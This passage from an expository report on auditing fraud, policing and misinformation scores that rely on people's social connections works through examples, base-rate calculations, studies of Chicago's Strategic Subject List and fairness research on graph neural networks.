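The exclusion plainly covers a lender that looks through an applicant's Facebook friends, but it is less clear what else it covers because neither article defines a social network. Researchers would call the phone records in Óskarsdóttir's work a social network, but a lawyer could argue that the term means websites. It is also unclear whether the exclusion applies when an applicant hands over her own account, as Lenddo's customers did, because the directive allows lenders to get information from the consumer. However, the exclusion would have little effect if lenders could avoid it by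 having applicants tick a consent box.

Payments are the largest gap in the ban because it covers external sources, and a bank that sees one customer pay another is using its own data. Shared addresses and devices aren't obviously social networks either. The general test in Article 18 may still rule out these links, since it requires information on the consumer's own circumstances. The default of a stranger who once bought her bicycle is hardly one of those, but a tenant's default might be, because it cuts her income. The test comes close to the question about repayment, but a lender can argue each case under it, which the ban doesn't allow for data from Facebook.

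The directive also governs only the assessment of whether someone can repay. Many lenders run a fraud check first. If Ana's lender rejected her at that stage, on the same four links and the same score of 0.53, it might never reach the assessment that the ban covers. An auditor who wants to know whether a link counts against borrowers therefore has to look at every model that can stop an application, including those the lender doesn't call credit scores.

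## Checking whether links predict wrongdoing

A link that an operator may lawfully count can still be useless as evidence. Ana's operator gives the share of flagged neighbours a weight of 0.6, assuming that people with flagged neighbours commit more fraud than people with similar files and no flagged neighbours. But fraudsters' neighbours may be riskier on average only because they live in poorer districts or work in the same struggling trade, and their own files may already show that. An auditor can test the assumption by taking past applicants whose own risk was 0.2, like Ana's, and comparing those who had flagged neighbours with those who had none. If equal shares of both groups turned out to be fraudsters, the links added nothing to the prediction.

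To test a whole model, an auditor builds two versions, one with the links and one without but otherwise identical, and compares them on the same cases. The cases should be later than the ones the models learned from, and each should include only the links and flags that existed on the day of scoring. If investigators looked into Ana in March and that led them to flag C in June, a test that scores Ana as of March but includes C's flag will make the links look far more predictive than they are. The outcomes should also come from inspections that neither version chose, because the choice of inspections determines which frauds are found.

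A quicker check for homophily is to count the links between fraudulent and honest companies. If 0.15 percent of the companies in a network are fraudulent and links form without regard to fraud, about 0.3 percent of links will join a fraudulent company to an honest one (2 × 0.0015 × 0.9985). A clearly lower share means that the fraudulent companies cluster. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues made a similar check on their insurance claims. Among claims that shared a party with a fraudulent claim, 0.269 percent on average were known frauds, compared with 0.154 percent among those that shared a party with a cleared claim. One shared party further out, the figures were 0.089 and 0.088 percent, so the difference had almost disappeared, although the spreading method carries suspicion at least that far. Even the clustering among claims that share a party is weak evidence if investigators who find one fraud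 go on to examine its neighbours, because known frauds will then cluster even if actual frauds do not.

### Belgian companies that share resources

Some Belgian companies run up social security debts and go bankrupt on purpose, and the people behind them carry on in a new company with the same resources. *GOTCHA!*, a 2017 paper by Véronique Van Vlasselaer and colleagues, describes a way to find these companies by scoring companies rather than people. The insurance researchers later drew on this paper.

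The method links two companies if they have used the same resources. Links and frauds lose weight as they age. A version of the personalised PageRank formula spreads suspicion from the known frauds through the network, and a classifier combines the resulting network features with each company's own data. The network held about 230,000 active companies a year, of which roughly 200 to 400 (0.09 to 0.18 percent) were known frauds. A homophily test showed that fraudulent companies were linked to each other more often than chance would produce.

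Van Vlasselaer and colleagues compared the full method with three simpler baselines, including a model that had only each company's own data, and reported that it found up to 55 percent more fraudsters. This is a proper test of what the links add, and it covered future frauds as well as past ones. However, the 55 percent is the best case, and the fraud labels came from the authorities' own findings. If inspectors were already following shared resources from one bankrupt company to the next, the links would predict where inspectors looked as well as where fraud occurred.

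Some companies the model flagged had no fraud label but went through what looked like ordinary bankruptcies. Van Vlasselaer and colleagues read these as likely frauds that nobody had caught. They may be right, since a deliberate bankruptcy is meant to look ordinary. But financial trouble can also spread without fraud between companies that share resources. A company that loses its main customer to bankruptcy may soon go bankrupt itself, and a model that had learned to recognise struggling companies would flag it too.

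The researchers count a flagged company as a success if it proves fraudulent, and as a probable success if it merely goes bankrupt. To test that interpretation, they needed a check whose result could have counted against it. Inspectors could have examined a random sample of the flagged bankrupt companies, mixed with unflagged bankrupt companies of the same size, age and sector, without knowing which were flagged. If they had found fraud equally often in both groups, the interpretation would have failed. A cheaper check would have been to trace where the resources went. After a planned bankruptcy, the staff, equipment and customers tend to reappear together in a new company, whereas after an honest one they should scatter.

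### How many flags are right

Fraud this rare makes most flags wrong, even when a model is good. Suppose a model catches 70 percent of the frauds among 230,000 companies and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the honest ones. With fraud at 0.15 percent there are 345 fraudulent companies, and the model catches about 242. There are also 229,655 honest companies, and 1 percent of those is about 2,297. Fewer than one flag in ten is right. The result depends heavily on the fraud rate:

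| Share of companies that are fraudulent | Frauds caught | Honest companies flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 percent | 145 | 2,298 | 5.9 percent |
| 0.15 percent | 242 | 2,297 | 9.5 percent |
| 0.18 percent | 290 | 2,296 | 11.2 percent |

Precision is the share of the model's flags that are right, and recall is the share of frauds it catches. For precision to reach one half in the middle row, the model could flag only about one in 950 honest companies.

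A model can improve by a large percentage and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. If a model without links caught 156 frauds, catching 55 percent more would bring the total to 242. With the same number of false flags, precision would rise from 6.4 to 9.5 percent.

Whether 9.5 percent is good enough depends on how the list is used. Inspectors would find fraud in 95 of every thousand companies on the list, compared with 1.5 of every thousand picked at random, so it is excellent for deciding which companies to inspect first. But an operator that froze payments to everyone on the list would be freezing payments to companies of which more than nine in ten are honest.

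### Later tests of network fraud detection

The insurance evidence since the Belgian study is mostly favourable. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues used frauds from five years as the starting points for suspicion scores, then tested their models on claims from the sixth. Models using only network features beat models using only the claim's own data, and combining the two worked better still. But the training and test claims came from the same year, and the researchers counted every uninvestigated claim as honest.

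*An engine to simulate insurance fraud network data* (2023) describes a way around the missing labels. The researchers generated 100 artificial data sets, so they knew which claims were fraudulent, even among those the simulated experts never examined. On these unexamined claims, a model with network columns again found fraud better than one without. No real insurer can run this check. However, the researchers had built a network effect into the simulated claims, so the result shows that a model can detect such an effect from incomplete labels when one exists, but not how often one exists in real fraud.

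Two tests on Bitcoin payments are less encouraging. Both use a public data set from Elliptic, a blockchain analytics company, with 203,769 transactions over 49 periods of about two weeks. The nodes are transactions and the links are flows of money between them. Khaleghpour (2026), in *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks*, trained models on the first 34 periods and tested them on the last eight, calculating each network column only from links that existed at the time. The AUC, the ranking measure used in the phone-record research, was:

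- 0.847 with the transaction's own columns;
- 0.853 after adding the network columns;
- 0.562 with the network columns alone, a little better than a coin toss.

*When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (Maganti, 2026) compared several graph neural networks with a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees and used no links directly. The random forest had an F1 score of 0.821, and the best graph network, GraphSAGE, had 0.689. F1 combines precision and recall and is high only when both are. To isolate the effect of the links, Maganti trained two identical networks, one with the links switched off, and gave each network's output to a random forest along with the original data. The F1 score was 0.699 with links and 0.680 without, so the links added about 0.02.

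Maganti also replaced the real links with random ones, and GraphSAGE improved from 0.290 to 0.380. Any auditor who can retrain a model can run this shuffling test, and a model that does no better with real links than with random ones isn't learning anything from who is connected to whom. This result deserves caution, though, because the shuffling may have improved a badly trained model. The score of 0.290 is far below the 0.689 that GraphSAGE reached when Maganti kept the test period out of training, and almost the same as the 0.294 it reached when the test period was left in.

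A bigger caveat for both studies is that the models "without links" did include link information, because 71 of the 165 columns that come with each transaction summarise its immediate neighbours. Those columns accounted for 17.6 percent of what the random forest relied on. The studies therefore show that elaborate network methods added little to simple neighbour columns, not that neighbours are uninformative. Links may have helped more in insurance because a garage or policyholder can appear in many claims, while Bitcoin transactions have only 2.3 neighbours on average. In the phone-record study of credit cards, contacts' arrears added nothing to the customer's own calling behaviour. This suggests that how much links help varies by setting, so an operator can't rely on another operator's result.

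Tests should also report each period separately, because a single average can hide a sudden drop in performance, as it would have in the Bitcoin data. The illicit share of labelled transactions fell from 11.1 percent in period 42 to 1.8 percent in period 43, which Maganti associates with the closure of illegal online markets. Every model then performed far worse, whether or not it used links. In one set-up, GraphSAGE's average F1 fell from 0.381 before the change to 0.028 after it.

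### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

The Chicago police's Strategic Subject List ranked people with arrest records by their risk of being killed. Version 1.0, built by the Illinois Institute of Technology, used only the number of people arrested with the subject who later became homicide victims and the number of such victims one co-arrest further away. The model counted links over five years and gave recent ones more weight, and each extra link raised the risk by more than the last. In early tests, it put the risk for people with many links at thousands of times that of the general public. This was implausible, so the developers capped the multiplier at 500. Police staff then adjusted the ranking using police intelligence, and on 26 March 2013 the department put 426 people on the list.

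Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated this version for RAND, a non-profit research organisation. The department wouldn't choose names at random, so they built a comparison group from 17,754 other arrestees with at least one link to a homicide victim. They weighted this group until it closely resembled the listed people in age, race, arrest history and other respects, and adjusted for the differences that remained. They then compared what happened to the two groups over the following year:

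| Outcome | Likelihood for listed people, relative to the matched group | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | No |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | No |
| Arrested for murder | 1.57 | No |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | Yes |
| Any weapon outcome | 1.18 | No |

The one clear difference between the listed people and the matched group rests on nine arrests against five, and since the study compared five outcomes, chance could still explain it. The list had no visible effect on murders in the city either. Homicides fell by about four a month when it came in, but Saunders and colleagues found similar or larger falls when they repeated the analysis as if the list had started in any of the previous six months.

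Saunders and colleagues evaluated the effects of the list and state that they did not assess whether the model was valid, but their counts give a rough idea of how well links predicted who would be killed. In the year after the list came out, 0.7 percent of the people on it were killed, compared with 0.36 percent of other arrestees with a link to a victim and 0.03 percent of arrestees with no link. Among arrestees who were not on the list, those with a link were therefore about twelve times as likely to be killed as those without one. Nobody compared people whose own records were similar, though, so some or all of the difference may come from age, neighbourhood or past arrests. Being killed was also rare even among people on the list, and 423 of the 426 were not killed. The other three were among the 405 people killed in Chicago that year.

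Later versions moved away from links. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists the inputs for versions 5 and 6, which were facts about the person, such as age at latest arrest, shootings suffered and weapons arrests. Neither version counted co-arrests, but version 5 counted gang affiliation, a tie to a group, as the description of the City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List* data confirms. The department's only training material for commanders, written for version 3, described co-arrests as an input, which was out of date by version 5. The inspector general does not list the inputs of versions 2 and 4. Criticism of "the list" as guilt by association is therefore well founded for version 1, probably right for version 3 and mostly wrong for the versions that gave scores to about 400,000 people.

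Nobody evaluated versions 2 to 5. By the time RAND published its report on version 1, the police were already using version 5. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that the scores had not changed between August 2016 and January 2019, so they ignored anything people had done or suffered in between. The models counted arrests that never led to a conviction, and people whom the police contacted because of a score could face harsher charges if arrested again. Officers could misread the scores badly. One district commander estimated that 95 percent of the people with a score were gang members or associates, but 16.3 percent were confirmed members according to the department's data. The police shut the programme down in November 2019.

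### When links decide who gets inspected

Saunders and colleagues relay a police explanation for the extra arrests, which is that officers looked at the people on the list as possible suspects when a shooting happened. The model had estimated who might be killed, but officers used it to look for people who might have killed someone.

That use also changes the data. Version 1 predicted homicide victims, and the police record a killing whether or not the victim was on a list. Later versions predicted whether someone would be the victim or the offender in a shooting, and people are usually recorded as offenders after an arrest. If officers check the list after each shooting, listed people become more likely to be arrested, which makes the list look more accurate. The Illinois Institute of Technology reported that 29 percent of the top 400 people on a later version were involved in gun violence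 within 18 months. Some of that may reflect accurate prediction, but the figure can't be taken at face value unless victims are counted separately from people arrested.

Links strengthen this loop because labelling one person also changes the scores of the people connected to them. Suppose a benefit agency has 10,000 clients with a flagged neighbour and 10,000 without, and 2 percent of each group commit fraud, so links don't predict fraud. The agency assumes they do, so it inspects 1,000 clients from the linked group and 100 from the other. It finds 20 frauds in the first and two in the second. Its records now show ten times as many known frauds among the linked clients, and a model trained on those records will give links more weight. The neighbours of the 20 newly flagged clients then join the linked group for the next round of inspections.

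Óskarsdóttir and colleagues' data could have contained this loop, since the insurer already treated a link to a known fraud as a reason to investigate. Among their models that used only columns about a claim's neighbours, the one predicting which claims the insurer had investigated kept the yes-or-no column for such a link. The one predicting fraud dropped that column but kept the fraction of nearby claims that were fraudulent. An auditor can make the same comparison elsewhere by training one model to predict inspections and another to predict fraud, then checking which model's predictions improve when it uses the link.

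Dividing frauds by inspections instead of by clients removes the error in the benefit agency's case. The fraud rate is then 2 percent in both groups, with 20 frauds in 1,000 inspections of linked clients and two in 100 of the others. But two frauds in 100 inspections are compatible with a true rate from 0.2 to 7 percent, so the agency would need many more inspections of unlinked clients, chosen at random, to be sure whether the groups differ.

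When fraud is rare, it takes many random inspections to find even a few cases. At the Belgian rate of 0.15 percent, 20,000 inspections would uncover about 30 frauds. Checking precision takes far fewer, because 300 random inspections of the 2,539 companies flagged in the worked example would find about 29. Recall is much harder to check because the 103 or so frauds that the model missed are spread among about 227,000 unflagged companies, or one in every 2,200. A claim to catch 70 percent of all fraud therefore nearly always rests on an assumption about companies that nobody inspected.

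An auditor can test whether the links help by comparing the people flagged by only one version of the model, since those flagged by both don't show which version is better. The operator scores everyone with and without links and sets the thresholds so that both versions flag the same number of people. The auditor draws one random sample from the people flagged only with links and another from those flagged only without, then mixes the files and gives them to inspectors who don't know which version flagged whom and can't see the neighbours' flags. If the inspectors find no more fraud in the first sample than in the second, the operator has no evidence that links improve its choices. Ana would be among the people flagged only with links, because her own risk of 0.2 is far too low for the model to flag her without them.

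## Measuring how much of a score comes from other people

Blind inspections can show whether links help an operator find fraud, but they take months. An auditor who can run the model can measure how much a score depends on other people without any inspections. Ana's score of 0.53 is the sum of 0.08 from her own file and 0.45 from B, C and D, so 85 percent of it comes from other people. Few models produce scores that can be split this easily, and Ana can't tell from the percentage whether the operator would have flagged her without those links.

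### Scoring people on their own data alone

To measure how much of a person's score comes from other people, the auditor removes all information about the person's neighbours from the model's input and scores the person again. Ana's score falls from 0.53 to 0.08, below the threshold of 0.5, so her flag disappears. A flag that disappears in this way is a link-dependent flag.

Deleting a person's neighbours can exaggerate how much of the score comes from them, however. Take a man whose own risk is 0.9 and half of whose neighbours have flags. His score is 0.36 + 0.30 = 0.66, and it drops to 0.36 without his neighbours, so his flag looks link-dependent too. Every flag under this rule would look link-dependent, because a person's own file can contribute at most 0.4 to the score. Yet this man's file would worry an investigator who knew nothing about his neighbours. Deletion can also mislead with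 a GNN, because if the model was trained only on people with neighbours, its score for someone without any may mean little.

A better comparison uses a separate model that uses only each person's own data, with a matched threshold, as in the blind inspections. Here the own-risk figure can serve as that model. If the threshold were 0.6, the man would keep his flag and Ana, at 0.2, would still lose hers.

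The second model has to be a good one. A careless own-data model misses people whom a careful one would flag, and the auditor then attributes too many flags to the links. Weak own-data baselines are common in research. *Revisiting the Necessity of Graph Learning and Common Graph Benchmarks* (2024) reports that on five of seven standard data sets, a well-tuned neural network without links did much better than earlier own-data baselines, and often beat published GNN results. The auditor can also attribute too few flags to the links if "own" columns already summarise the neighbours, as many of the Bitcoin columns did. If Ana's file had a column for the number of flagged people at her address, the auditor would have to remove it too.

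### Changing one neighbour's label

Own-data scoring measures the neighbours' combined effect. To see which of them matter, the auditor changes one label at a time and reruns the model. Removing the flag from B, C or D alone would lower Ana's score to 0.38, too low for her to be flagged, so her flag stands only if all three labels and all three links are right. An investigator who can check only one record before writing to Ana should pick the least reliable of the three, probably the phone.

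The test can miss a score's dependence on several neighbours together. If E were also flagged, Ana would score 0.68, and clearing any one neighbour would leave her at 0.53, which is still flagged. No single neighbour would seem to matter, although she would score 0.08 without any of the four. The auditor should therefore also change labels in pairs and record the smallest number of changes that removes the flag. For Ana, that number is one in the actual data and two if E is also flagged.

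In a system where neighbours' estimates affect each other, the auditor has to rerun the whole network, because a change to B may alter the scores of people between B and Ana. The auditor should also test "flagged", "cleared" and "never examined" as separate states, because some methods, such as the spreading score in the insurance research, treat the last two alike.

### False positives by number of flagged neighbours

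The false-positive rate is the share of honest people whom a model flags. Calculating it separately for people with no flagged neighbours, one, two and so on shows which of these groups the model wrongly flags most often. The table below applies Ana's rule to someone with four neighbours. Its last column assumes that own risk is at least 0.875 for 1 percent of honest people, at least 0.5 for 5 percent, and at least 0.125 for 60 percent.

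| Flagged neighbours out of four | Lowest own risk that leads to a flag | Honest people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, the rule never flags them | 0 percent |
| 1 | 0.875 | 1 percent |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 percent |
| 3 | 0.125 | 60 percent |
| 4 | 0, the rule flags everyone | 100 percent |

If people with flagged neighbours commit more fraud, any model that uses this will also flag more of the honest people among them, so a rising rate doesn't prove that the links are useless. But the table shows that an honest person with four flagged neighbours would be flagged whatever their own file contained.

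The accuracy of these rates depends on how well the operator knows who is honest, so the rates should come from random inspections. The auditor also needs a separate table for each number of neighbours, because the rule uses the share of neighbours with flags.

### The share of flags that depend on links

The main figure in the audit report is the share of all flags that are link-dependent. If an operator flags 1,000 people and 640 of them lose their flags when the own-data model scores them, the share is 64 percent.

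A high share does not by itself prove that the model is wrong. If a model catches a ring of ten ordinary-looking accounts through their shared phone, all ten flags are link-dependent and correct. A share of zero would mean that the operator gains nothing by collecting data on people's connections.

The share becomes informative alongside inspection results. Suppose inspectors find fraud in 10 percent of the 640 cases. The operator has caught 64 fraudsters through their links and put 576 honest people under suspicion because of somebody else's record. The blind comparison with people flagged only by the own-data model shows whether that was worthwhile.

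Even if the links find more fraud, using them may violate individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar results. *FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) measures departures from this principle by squaring the difference between the model's outputs for each pair of people, multiplying by how similar the two are, and summing over all pairs. It then adds the total to the training objective as a penalty. A stranger with exactly Ana's file but no flagged neighbours scores 0.08, which is 0.45 below Ana, so the squared difference is about 0.20. This gap is unfair if similarity depends only on the files, which are identical, but not if neighbours count as a relevant difference. *FairExpand* leaves the definition of similarity to domain experts, so its formula doesn't determine whether Ana's links should count. That depends on the four questions about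 choice, relevance, escape and origin.

### How the same file leads to different results in different communities

Link-dependent flags can also fall unevenly on whole groups. Suppose two districts have the same fraud rate, but the operator inspects one of them twice as often and so finds twice as many frauds. In the heavily inspected district 30 percent of people have a flag, and in the other 15 percent. Everyone has four neighbours, all from their own district, and an own risk of 0.2, so the rule flags anyone with at least three flagged neighbours. If each neighbour has a flag with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a flag is

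4 × p³ × (1 − p) + p⁴

The first term covers the four ways of having exactly three flagged neighbours, and the second covers having four.

- At p = 0.15 this is 4 × 0.003375 × 0.85 + 0.0005 = 0.012, or 1.2 percent.
- At p = 0.30 it is 4 × 0.027 × 0.70 + 0.0081 = 0.084, or 8.4 percent.

Doubling the inspection rate produced seven times as many flags among people whose own data are identical. The rule requires three flagged neighbours, and doubling the chance of each makes three about eight times as likely. A model that used only each person's own data would treat the two districts the same. The new flags also raise p for the next run, so inspections create a feedback loop.

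The weakest assumption here is that neighbours' flags are independent, since flags tend to cluster. If a person's four neighbours always either all had flags or all had none, the rule would flag 15 percent of people in one district and 30 percent in the other. The second rate would be only twice the first, but the rule would flag far more people in both districts. The calculation also assumes that nobody has neighbours in the other district. If one neighbour in four came from there, the rates would be 2.1 and 5.5 percent, and if two did, the rates would be equal.

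### Why removing the protected attribute does not help

Ana's rule doesn't use race, origin, sex or district, yet it produced the sevenfold difference. A model can pick up a person's group from their neighbours even when the data has no column for it. *FairGSE* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in part of Pokec, a Slovak social network, users have an average of 16.5 links, including only 0.73 links to users in another region. Anything in the neighbours' records that suggests their region therefore suggests the user's region too.

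Averaging over neighbours strengthens such hints. Suppose one column, such as preferred language, correctly indicates a person's group 70 percent of the time. Following the majority among the person and four neighbours from the same group raises the accuracy to 84 percent, and using sixteen such neighbours raises it to 96 percent. A GNN layer does this kind of averaging for every column at once.

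### What experiments on graph neural networks have found

Most researchers measure group differences with the statistical parity gap, the difference between two groups in the share of people a model puts in a given class. In the two districts the gap is 8.4 − 1.2 = 7.2 percentage points. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports gaps of 1.6 to 14.7 points on five data sets for a plain GNN that did not have the protected attribute as an input.

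A gap alone doesn't show that the links caused it. For that, an auditor needs the same data with and without links. Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, made this comparison between an ordinary neural network on own data and a standard GNN:

| Data set and protected attribute | Where the links come from | Gap without links | Gap with links | Accuracy without and with links |
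|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, gender | Similar records | 7.3 | 36.7 | 71.4, 71.5 |
| US bail decisions, race | Similar records | 0.8 | 7.4 | 88.1, 84.5 |
| Credit card default, age | Similar records | 2.3 | 11.5 | 76.9, 73.6 |
| Pokec-z, region | Real friendships | 2.8 | 4.8 | 65.2, 69.4 |
| Pokec-n, region | Real friendships | 6.6 | 7.8 | 67.4, 70.2 |
| NBA players, nationality | Real Twitter ties | 4.0 | 2.0 | 67.3, 72.0 |
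| NBA and baseball players, race | Real Twitter follows | 30.4 | 81.1 | 66.9, 95.2 |

The largest increases in the credit and bail data come from artificial networks. Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, made them from ordinary tables by linking any two people whose records were similar enough, with cut-offs of 80, 60 and 70 percent of the maximum similarity. These links add no information beyond what the records already contain, which is probably why accuracy stayed flat or fell. The results are weak evidence about networks built from phone calls or shared addresses, but they are a reason for caution for any operator that links customers with similar records.

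On the real networks, the links improved accuracy but had a mixed effect on the gap. It grew slightly on Pokec, shrank among the NBA players, and jumped to 81 points when the task was to tell basketball players from baseball players. In that last data set, about 92 percent of one racial group played one of the sports, compared with 7 percent of the other, so the true difference was about 85 points. The GNN was predicting the sport correctly, and the parity gap can't distinguish that from amplified bias.

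Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks*, also found little sign that links widen gaps in general. Averaged over their benchmarks, the gap was 8.6 points for a standard GNN and 8.5 for an own-data network, and the variation between data sets was larger than either figure. Results for a single data set are also unreliable. On the credit card data, the gap for a plain GNN is 3.5 points in Lu and colleagues' tests, 11.5 in Qian and colleagues' and 14.6 in Ye and colleagues'. Part of the reason may be that Lu and colleagues' version of the data has about a tenth as many links as Qian and colleagues'. Qian and colleagues also found that one model's gap on the German data ranged from 2.6 to 8.2 points depending only on how they chose which stage of training to keep.

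None of these data sets records fraud found through real connections, so an operator has to run the comparison on its own data. It should report more than the parity gap, because the usual measures conflict. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) reviews proofs that a model can't give groups equal flag rates, equal error rates and scores with the same meaning all at once when the groups' true rates differ. Suppose 2 percent of one group and 4 percent of another commit fraud, and a model catches 70 percent of fraudsters and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest people in both groups. It will flag 2.4 percent of the first group and 3.8 percent of the second, and 59 percent of the flags in the first group will be right, compared with 74 percent in the second.

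Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, warn that forcing equal flag rates on groups whose true rates differ can make a model inaccurate. In the two districts, the true rates are equal, so the whole gap is an error. An auditor can find out which situation applies only through random inspections. For fraud flags, the difference in false-positive rates is usually the most useful single figure, because it measures how much more often honest people are wrongly flagged in one group than in the other.

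### Remedies and what they cost

Researchers have tried three main ways to shrink the gap: editing the links, changing how much neighbours count, and adding a constraint to the model. Applied to the two districts, simple versions of each give these results:

| Change to the rule | Flagged, lightly inspected district | Flagged, heavily inspected district |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 percent | 8.4 percent |
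| Swap one neighbour for someone from the other district | 2.1 percent | 5.5 percent |
| Count own file and neighbours equally | 0.05 percent | 0.8 percent |
| Shift both districts' neighbour shares to the same average | 1.2 percent | 0.8 percent |

Editing links narrows the gap, but this version bases people's scores partly on strangers. Giving neighbours less weight removes most of the flags, including correct ones, and leaves the rest even more lopsided, at sixteen to one. The shift nearly closes the gap by subtracting 0.075 from each person's share of flagged neighbours in the heavily inspected district and adding 0.075 in the other. A person with three flagged neighbours out of four then scores 0.485 in the heavily inspected district and 0.575 in the other, so the operator flags that person only in the other district.

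Real versions are more careful. Lu and colleagues target links between two members of the same group when either has many links or the two share a neighbour. During training their method randomly drops 10 to 30 percent of these links and gives the rest 70 to 90 percent of their usual weight. It also penalises the parity gap directly. To find out which part did the work, they removed each in turn:

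| Data set | Gap with both parts | Without link filtering | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBA (real Twitter ties) | 2.3 | 9.2 | 6.5 |
| Credit (similar records) | 1.5 | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| Income (similar records) | 3.4 | 2.9 | 21.8 |

On the two similarity networks, the penalty closed the gap, and dropping links at random worked as well as choosing which ones to drop. The penalty lowered accuracy on Income by 1.7 points. Filtering seems to have helped on the NBA network, but that network has only 403 players. Wo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing*, object that dropping links can also remove information unrelated to the protected attribute. That matters for fraud detection, where a tight cluster around a busy account may be a sign of a fraud ring.

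Researchers who reweight links disagree about which way to adjust the weights. Ye and colleagues adjust them so that the model draws more evenly on different groups. *FnRGNN* (Park and Lim, 2025), which predicts amounts instead of classes, gives links between groups less weight and relies on training penalties to bring the groups' predictions together. Kariotakis and Konar (2026) tested FnRGNN on Pokec-z in *FairProp*. They found that FnRGNN cut the difference between the groups' average predictions from 0.091 to 0.004, but raised the average error by a quarter compared with a plain GNN.

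Kariotakis and Konar's own method uses a constraint that works like the shift in the districts. Each time the network averages over neighbours, the method moves everyone's numbers so that all groups have the same mean. On two real networks, it reduced the parity gap from 5.2 to 0.7 points (Pokec-z) and from 6.6 to 0.2 (Pokec-n). On two similarity networks, the gap fell from 3.5 to 0.4 (credit cards) and from 18.4 to 3.5 (bail). Accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points. Predictions worsened more when they predicted amounts on the German credit data, where the average error rose from 0.404 to 0.481.

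Accuracy can rise even when a remedy makes predictions worse for the smaller class. On the credit card data, where 78 percent of clients belong to one class, Ye and colleagues found that an earlier method called FairSIN cut the parity gap from 14.6 to 0.5 points while accuracy rose from 75.7 to 77.9 percent. It did this by putting nearly everyone in the larger class, including 99.8 percent of the clients who belonged in the smaller one. Because giving everyone the same label closes a parity gap, an auditor should ask for error rates in both classes before and after any remedy. Ye and colleagues' own method left a gap of 5.1 points but misclassified 41 percent of the smaller class, slightly fewer than the plain GNN.

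Sometimes the simplest remedy is to leave the links out. In Pérez-Peralta and colleagues' tests, an own-data model that gave some training examples extra weight to balance the groups averaged 70.3 percent accuracy and a gap of 5.2 points, compared with 66.4 percent and 8.6 points for the standard GNN. The differences are within the error margins, but they give no reason to prefer the GNN on those data. An operator also can't assume that a remedy that worked on someone else's network will work on their own. *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* (2026) describes link-prediction tests on artificial networks, in which the gaps and the success of the remedies both depended on the network's shape, even with homophily held constant.

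Most of these methods also need the protected attribute, if only during training. Kariotakis and Konar's constraint needs the group of every person it scores, because it shifts people according to their group. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues point out that the attribute may be protected and unusable in some settings, and many operators have never collected it. *Grad2Fair* (2026) trains without it. The method trains one model to exaggerate the bias, then trains a second that gives extra weight to the people the first got wrong, on the theory that many of them belong to the minority. An operator would still need group data for at least a sample of people to check whether the gap had closed.

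## Auditing platform scores based on followers and sharers

Social platforms record who follows an account, who shares a post and which accounts use the same phone. A misinformation-detection system may score a story by the people who share it, or a person by the stories they share. An abuse-detection system may score an account by its followers, or by another account that seems to have the same owner. The penalty for a bad score is often a smaller audience, and people who aren't notified may assume that nobody was interested in their posts.

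### Judging a story by who shares it

In *Fake News Detection on Social Media using Geometric Deep Learning*, Monti, Frasca and colleagues (2019) collected tweets, posted by 202,375 users between 2013 and 2018, that spread 1,084 claims fact-checkers had rated true or false. For each story, the researchers built a network whose nodes were tweets, each with data about its author. They linked two tweets if one author followed the other or if the story had passed between them. A GNN then classified the whole network as true or fake.

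The model's AUC was 0.927, and it stayed near 0.90 when the model used only the users' profiles and the network. Users with a record of sharing false stories also clustered together in the follower network.

Some of the links were guesses, however, like the "presumed cohabitants" in Danish benefit data. Monti and colleagues assumed that retweeters had found a story through the account they followed that had shared it most recently before the retweet. If a retweeter followed none of the earlier sharers, the researchers assumed the source was the earlier sharer with the most followers.

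Monti and colleagues also tested later stories and saw performance decline slightly after 180 days. *Revisiting Fake News Detection* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found larger losses, of up to 8.6 points of F1, when existing network methods had to train without information from the future. *Unseen Fake News Detection Through Casual Debiasing* (2025) notes that false stories often concern topics absent from the training data, and attributes poor results on these stories to biased training samples.

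New users are a harder case, since they have no history. Karnam, Kundu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Challenges in Fake News Detection*, trained three GNNs on older Reddit posts and tested them on newer ones. They grouped the test posts by how many of the people involved had appeared in the training data:

| Share of the people who were in the training data | Accuracy with text alone | With users' histories | With borrowed histories for new users |
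|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 83–86 percent | 93 percent | 93 percent |
| Some, up to half | 78–83 percent | 89–90 percent | 88–89 percent |
| None | 66–69 percent | 63–69 percent | 72–76 percent |

The last row covers 18 percent of the test posts, and a model that labelled them all true would have scored 59 percent. The network's advantage therefore came from recognising people. The borrowed histories restored some of that advantage, but they are averages from known users who wrote similar things, so a newcomer's post can look suspicious because of the histories of strangers who write in a similar way.

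The links between sharers may matter less than the sharers themselves. Karn and Jensen (2025), in *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News*, examined two data sets that more than 1,500 studies cite. On the larger one, GossipCop, five graph neural networks (GNNs) got between 91.2 and 96.1 percent right, and a plain neural network that ignored the links got 90.8. When they rewired the links at random, GNN accuracy stayed above 90 percent. The plain network still averaged the data on everyone who had shared a story, so this result doesn't rule out that such systems judge by association. It suggests that an operator could drop the record of who passed the story to whom with little loss of accuracy, at least where most people share directly from the original post, as more than three quarters did here.

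### Judging a person by what they share

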